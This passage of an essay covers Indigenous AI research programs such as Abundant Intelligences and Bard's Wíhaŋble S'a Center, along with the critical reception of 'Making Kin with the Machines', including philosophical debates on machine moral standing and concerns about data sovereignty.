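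The Pod began with the complaint that existing AI tools for farmers focus on getting as much as possible out of the land. It plans software to help people make decisions about land using both soil science and Hawaiian practice, including ʻāina momona, the deliberate cultivation of abundance. The software would record conventional measurements along with a landscape's history and its ties to other landscapes, as Hawaiian cultural practices preserve them. Surrounding screens would show both kinds of information together. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge* lists the university's co-applicants for the grant, including people from computer science, Hawaiian studies and environmental management. One of them, Kamuela Enos, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that communities should be able to adapt new things to their own well-being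 while staying accountable for the problems "baked in with any new idea".

The Pod has changed what ʻĀIna means. Arista suggested treating AI as people treat the land that feeds them. The Pod wants to use AI as a "decision support tool" for looking after the actual land, and the reciprocal relationship it hopes to support is between people and soil. "Making Kin with the Machines" objected to thinking of AI as a tool. Still, the Pod's version solves a problem in Arista's, which did not explain what an AI would do to deserve being called land. Software that helped restore soil would help feed people, and anyone could check whether the soil had improved.

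### Dreams and beadwork at Bard College

Kite directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center at Bard College in New York. "Wíhaŋble S'a" is Lakota for "dreamer". The center is a Pod, and Bard College (2024) announced that the US National Endowment for the Humanities had designated it a research center on AI. The endowment gave the center $500,000. Its community partners are Racing Magpie in Rapid City, South Dakota, and Forge Project in Taghkanic, New York, according to the Wíhaŋble S’a Center for Indigenous AI.

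Kite believes that the symbols in Lakota women's quillwork and beadwork form an ancient language that comes from dreams and visions. Chronogram reports that the center's researchers record people's brain activity with an EEG machine while they bead, to test whether beading brings on a dreamlike state. The researchers use machine-learning tools to help interpret the recordings. The team also turns Lakota symbols into sculptures and musical scores, and student musicians have played the scores at the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art. The magazine reports no findings from the EEG study, and even if beading clearly resembled dreaming, that would not show where the symbols come from.

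Another project, "Cosmologyscape", with the artist Alisha B. Wormsley, uses algorithms to translate dreams into symbols, which appear on quilts and other works. Bard College (2025) reported a $93,000 grant for it from the Wagner Foundation.

Kite's Pod has kept more of the essay's thinking about non-humans than the Hawaiʻi Pod has. At its open house in March 2026, visitors scraped a deer hide and tasted maple sap, and Kite spoke of giving back more than people take "from the land, the deer, the trees". Kite also still traces computers to the places their materials come from. But that day people fed, thanked and honoured people, deer and trees, while AI came up mainly as something to build well. Kite told Chronogram that an ethical computing system would need work on every level, "so we're just at the beginning now".

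### What changed after 2018

The 2024 list has no Cree Pod, so no group is dedicated to Pechawis's proposals for Cree programming languages and for welcoming AIs built by others, although Cree people may work elsewhere in the program. One Pod, at the University of Lethbridge and Western University, works with Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories. The other, in Aotearoa New Zealand, works from Māori ideas of language, health and hapū, or kinship group. The program anchors its Pods in existing laboratories, so the absence of a Cree Pod may reflect where those laboratories are rather than a judgement about Cree thought.

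Kinship with machines is less prominent in the program than in the essay. None of the three research questions is about whether an AI is a relative or what people owe it. The 2024 paper gives much more space to Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to own and control data about them or drawn from their knowledge. Lewis and colleagues adopt two existing sets of principles, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) and CARE, and promise agreements under which communities keep their rights, benefit directly and share decisions about use. They also plan a summer school for Indigenous learners and want Indigenous practitioners to make the decisions that guide AI. These measures answer the dinner guest better than Pechawis's appeal to love did, because they change who has power over the technology.

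Even the essay's complaint about human-centred AI has softened. The four authors had faulted Ito for welcoming engineering guidelines that call for design "around human well-being", and in 2020 the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group criticised the same guidelines for making human well-being the goal. In 2024, Lewis and colleagues describe their own aim as new methods that "prioritize human well-being, equality, and justice". They may have used the phrase because the paper began as a grant application, and it does not mean they have given up the older view. They still speak of duties to other beings and of AI's place in "our web of relations", and in the conclusion they ask who will "look after, care for, and develop these AI". But they no longer treat the machine's standing as a question the research has to settle.

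Lewis told The Eastern Door, "We're not boosters." In Lewis's view, AI will happen whether or not Indigenous people take part, and ignoring it would be worse for them than trying to build their own. Lewis acknowledged that not everyone agrees.

### Admitted risks and results so far

Lewis and colleagues write that the most serious risk is that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing may prove too difficult, or may not change AI research in the way they think necessary. The gaps between the knowledge systems "might be too wide to meaningfully bridge together". Relationships across so many cultures and institutions may also be hard to maintain. Many communities are sceptical about sharing knowledge with universities and companies because researchers have often taken it for others' profit.

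They add that the program would be worthwhile even if it fell short, because it would leave behind a network of researchers, more Indigenous people trained in AI, and models for governing data. This is plausible, but the program could produce all these benefits without confirming the theory that intelligence lies in relations.

The program started slowly. Lewis told The Eastern Door after the 2024 paper came out that the team had spent most of the previous year "putting the plumbing in place", hiring staff and writing policies. Kite's center has since produced artworks and begun its EEG study. It has not yet carried out its plan to store neural and dream data on sovereign Indigenous land under rules set by elders, a system modelled on the work of Māori researchers.

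In July 2026, Abundant Intelligences and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held their second Indigenous AI Gathering. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) reports more than 45 speakers and over 230 in-person attendees. Participants presented several prototypes, including LandLens, which helps Indigenous nations assess the cumulative effects of land development. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports that the teams designed their systems to run locally, with no data leaving the network. These prototypes show that small teams can build data sovereignty into software, but they came from Mila's seven-week training program, not from the Pods. Abundant Intelligences plans to begin its main work on the technical problems of AI in March 2027.

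## How the essay has been received and disputed

Researchers in the Abundant Intelligences program no longer expect their work to settle the question of machines' standing, but readers outside the program still turn to "Making Kin with the Machines" for the idea that a machine could be a relative. Several of these readers have welcomed the idea, and the sharpest challenges to it come from people writing about other subjects.

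### The book and the first summaries

Ito had planned a printed book to follow the journal issue. When the MIT Press published *Against Reduction* in 2021, the title page listed Arista, nine other authors and Kate Darling, who wrote the introduction, but not Ito. In its description of the book, the publisher credits Ito's manifesto as the inspiration but does not explain his absence. "Making Kin with the Machines" is the first of the book's seven essays, which include Sasha Costanza-Chock on design justice and Jaclyn Sawyer on what technology could learn from social work.

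The book's subtitle and description suit the essay badly. The subtitle is "Designing a Human Future with Machines", and the description includes the question "What is human flourishing in an age of machine intelligence". "Making Kin with the Machines" had objected to this emphasis on human flourishing.

In May 2021 Muriam Fancy summarised the essay by Lewis and colleagues for the non-profit Montreal AI Ethics Institute and urged everyone to read it in full. Fancy presents Pechawis's Cree programming languages as a way to reduce the harm AI does to communities, and says the essay "further proves" that Indigenous epistemology can help people build a better future with AI. The four authors claimed less, since they did not know whether their frameworks would scale. Gupta, Ganapini and Sweidan (2021) included the piece in the institute's *State of AI Ethics* report, in a section for an "eclectic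 mix of topics", alongside summaries about Google Maps and trust in AI.

### A sympathetic reading from anthropology

Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) discuss the essay at more length in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*. They accept Arista's standard of mutual benefit and Kite's argument about mining. They read the three authors together as calling on people to reimagine AI as non-human kin and to develop languages, protocols and supply chains that support that relationship.

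The article leaves out the dinner guests who opposed the idea and Goulet's expectation that many Cree people would refuse it. As a result, Pechawis seems more confident in the article than in the essay, and the people around him seem more united. The article is also partly a colleague's account, since Hudson led a Māori technology project whose team included Whaanga, now co-director of Abundant Intelligences.

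Sapignoli and Hudson express doubts only about the wider movement. They worry that people may value Indigenous thought only as an alternative to Western technology, and so overlook how much Indigenous people already use and reshape that technology. A more serious concern is that the AI industry may recognise "Indigenous AI" while leaving its own systems largely unchanged. This second concern also applies closely to the essay, although Sapignoli and Hudson do not apply it there. A company could easily adopt the language of kinship and go on collecting data and buying minerals as before.

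Their article also offers modest support for the essay's claim that knowledge depends on place. In 2020, researchers held three gatherings about AI with Māori and Pacific communities in Aotearoa. People at the gathering in a university meeting room discussed only risks and benefits. At the other two, where people were restoring a carved post or drinking kava together, they discussed where AI had its origin and whether any gods were associated with it. Three meetings are too few to show whether the setting or the participants caused the difference.

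The field is still small. Sapignoli and Hudson cite a review by Perera and colleagues that found 53 peer-reviewed publications on AI and Indigenous knowledge between 2013 and 2023. Indigenous researchers led six of them.

### Does moral standing come from relationships?

Philosophers had been arguing about the moral standing of machines before the essay appeared. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, describe the usual method as deducing that a being has moral status because it has a property, such as sentience, that is enough for that status. They object that nobody can be sure which property matters or whether a given machine has it.

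Their alternative reverses the order. People meet a being, respond to it as someone or something, and then find in it the properties that justify their response. On this view, an AI's standing depends on its place in human society and how people treat it.

The two philosophers cite the essay once, as a source on "various indigenous traditions that focus on our shared kinship with the machines". This description is inaccurate because the traditions concern kinship with land, animals, plants and stones. "Making Kin with the Machines", written by four people, proposes extending that kinship to machines.

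The essay also differs from their theory, though both are called "relational". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold that we can never know what a thing is in itself. Kite writes that the first step toward a relationship is to know that "non-humans are beings in the first place". In her account, a stone sees and knows whether or not anyone responds to it. She therefore begins with a claim about what exists, as the sentience theorists do, but her claim covers far more beings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's defence does not automatically apply to the essay, but the same two objections do.

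Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio argue that without fixed criteria, moral judgements will vary between settings. Coeckelbergh replies that moral status becomes a social fact within a community, so individuals cannot make it up. By that test, AI was not kin at Pechawis's table in 2018, because most of his guests refused to accept it as kin. The reply also works better for beings that live in one place. A single AI system can serve many communities at once, and if one calls it a younger brother and another calls it a product, its owner still has to decide whether to switch it off.

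Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a different objection, that relational theories implicitly rely on properties, because how people relate to a being depends on what it is like. Goulet's remark about the baby giraffe supports Sætra. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties matter, but as they appear to people within a relationship. Their answer is consistent, but it gives manufacturers a good deal of power, since they can design a machine to appear affectionate.

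Joshua Gellers, who connects robot rights with animal and environmental law, defends Coeckelbergh on this point, noting that he leaves room for properties as they appear in a "social-ecological context". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that environmental ethics has always needed a relational approach, because the usual lists of morally important capacities do not fit mountains, rivers and forests. This part of the debate is closest to the essay, which starts from land and stones. The comparison is limited, though, because people usually claim standing for a river to protect it from those who profit from it, while a company could profit from having its AI recognised as a relative.

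### Does the question distract from harm to people?

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject the whole discussion of robot rights. They argue that robots are human artefacts and that debating their rights draws attention away from the people AI harms, including the poorly paid workers it relies on and those who suffer from biased systems.

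The essay partly answers this objection, because it calls for duties rather than rights, and most of the duties it specifies are owed to people and the earth. The authors also warn that slavery harms the master, which is a concern about human welfare, but they give no evidence that people who order chatbots around treat other people worse.

Birhane and van Dijk could answer that all of these concerns still apply if AI is not kin to anyone, and that seems right. Kinship may still give some people a stronger motive to act on them, but whether it does depends on the particular community.

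### The Australian study and the "AI Elder"

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call for research into how people actually decide which beings matter. A small study from Macquarie University in Sydney offers some. In *Relational futures*, Carlson and Worrell examined how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people encounter and respond to AI, including chatbots, automated decisions and AI companions. They surveyed 36 people online and held yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants. Their findings are preliminary, and the project continues.

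In *Been briefed*, a summary of the report, Bledsoe (2026) says the participants used AI a great deal but had mixed confidence in it. Bledsoe lists "false relationality" among their concerns and explains it as AI bypassing "reciprocal and culturally grounded relationships", a phrase from the report. The worry is that a system can imitate closeness without taking on the duties that come with it.

The researchers tested this by showing participants an AI-generated picture of an invented "AI Elder", an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear, and asking whether such an Elder could be useful, for example for reconnecting to culture. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, call the reaction "blunt". Participants asked whom the Elder would speak for, whom it would answer to, and how it could have a real relationship with a community. Carlson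 and Worrell do not say how many participants objected, and the study is too small to show how common the view is.

Carlson and Worrell conclude that people trust Elders because of their relationships, responsibilities and accountability over time, and that AI "can't be held accountable, can't carry obligation". Their article does not mention "Making Kin with the Machines", but if they are right, their conclusion is a serious problem for the essay, because kinship in the traditions it draws on consists largely of obligations.

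A defender of the essay could reply that an Elder has authority a younger sibling lacks. Goulet began with the word for a younger brother or sister, so a community could refuse an AI Elder and still accept an AI as a younger sibling. A defender could also point out that nobody can hold a stone to account, yet Kite's grandfather called stones ancestors, so in at least one tradition accountability is not a condition of kinship. But an AI, unlike a stone, has an owner who can change what it tells people, which weakens the second reply because participants wanted to know whom the AI Elder would answer to.

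The participants did not reject technology outright. One feared that Indigenous people would "get left behind" if they had no part in designing AI, which is close to Lewis's reason for building it. Carlson and Worrell also contributed to *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures* (2025), a community workshop's statement of a ten-year vision for AI. But *Relational Futures* (2026) recommends "clear limits on the use of AI in care and relational contexts". Pechawis would set the limits elsewhere, since he could imagine some AIs at sacred ceremonies.

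### Theft of songs, data and language

Other Indigenous critics in 2026 were less concerned with what AI is than with how companies obtained its material. Niigaan Sinclair, an Anishinaabe writer, called AI "basically theft" in a column at the start of the school year. In *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, Sinclair (2026) defines theft as using someone's ideas and creations without their consent. This definition covers much ordinary human borrowing, but it would not cover an AI system whose contributors had all agreed.

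Musicians objected that AI companies had used well-known Australian and New Zealand songs without permission. Husband (2026) reported on these revelations in June in *Dame Hinewehi Mohi*.

*Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig compares the taking of data with the taking of land. Craig traces a history from the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed other peoples' territory, through colonial surveys of Māori families to present-day AI. Surveyors mapped the land before others took it, and the profits went elsewhere. Craig expects companies to do the same with data and then sell Māori their own knowledge and genealogy back. At Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, Craig and others are working out how to recover data about their land and water and store it on their own land.

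Craig uses Māori frameworks in which information is a living treasure with a life force, a genealogy and sacred restrictions, and people are its stewards rather than its owners. This complicates "Making Kin with the Machines", which discusses whether the machine is a relative but covers the words and songs inside it much less. If those already have a genealogy, a family could see an AI trained on them as a place where its relatives are held without permission.

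### Pechawis's hope, eight years later

Pechawis hoped that Cree hosts would bring AIs into the community by teaching them the language. AI has since learned some Indigenous languages, but mostly without such hosts. ChatGPT, for example, could help with Māori verse although no Māori community had invited it in. At New Zealand's national kapa haka (Māori performing arts) festival in 2025, the group Angitū performed a haka about AI, part of which they had composed with ChatGPT and then refined. Their leader, Pere Wihongi, also warned of the technology's dangers.

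Te Taka Keegan, who earlier led the development of Google's Māori-language interface, has tested how well AI models answer questions in Māori and found ways to improve their answers. But Keegan argues that when such systems learn and spread a language without Indigenous oversight, they "displace the authority of the people who have historically protected and nurtured" it. This reverses the order Pechawis expected, since a company can now acquire the language first and leave the community to ask for a relationship afterwards.

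Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, comes closer to what he had in mind. Sapignoli and Hudson report that about 2,500 people contributed more than 200,000 recorded phrases in ten days, which gave the broadcaster 300 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku Media used its speech data to build Māori speech recognition and a transcription service, under a licence that requires any use of the data to benefit Māori. The contributors taught a machine their language on their own terms, but the result is a tool, and the relationships that made it possible were between the broadcaster and its community.

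### Which expectations events have overtaken

The four authors expected human-level machines to be a long way off, an expectation that has held up poorly. General-purpose systems now converse, write and program well enough to do work that the authors placed in a distant future, and Sinclair treats ten-page essays by AI as an everyday problem for teachers. Pechawis imagined machines as guests who were conscious as well as sociable. Today's systems are sociable, but nobody has established that any of them is conscious.

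Pechawis's plan for Cree programmers to build their own AI also looks harder now that a few companies train the very large models that everyone else adapts. Keegan thinks an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much, and proposes adapting existing models by giving them controlled access to Māori knowledge held in Māori repositories. Hudson's project began with hopes of a new approach but also ended up adapting existing technology. Indigenous developers can still decide what a model can access, but they have much less say over its original training.

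Pechawis's fear of unaccountable systems acting for governments, by contrast, was already coming true when he wrote. Carlson and Worrell point to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare. It used a crude automated method of averaging people's incomes, so the harm he feared did not require an intelligent machine.

The growth of data centres has made Kite's argument about mines and stones more pressing, though the argument never depended on a forecast. Keolu Fox, a Hawaiian geneticist, and colleagues have proposed small data centres on tribal land that run on renewable energy under Indigenous control. Their model is the ahupuaʻa, the Hawaiian system for managing land and water from the mountains to the sea, in which people take what they need only while the environment can sustain it.
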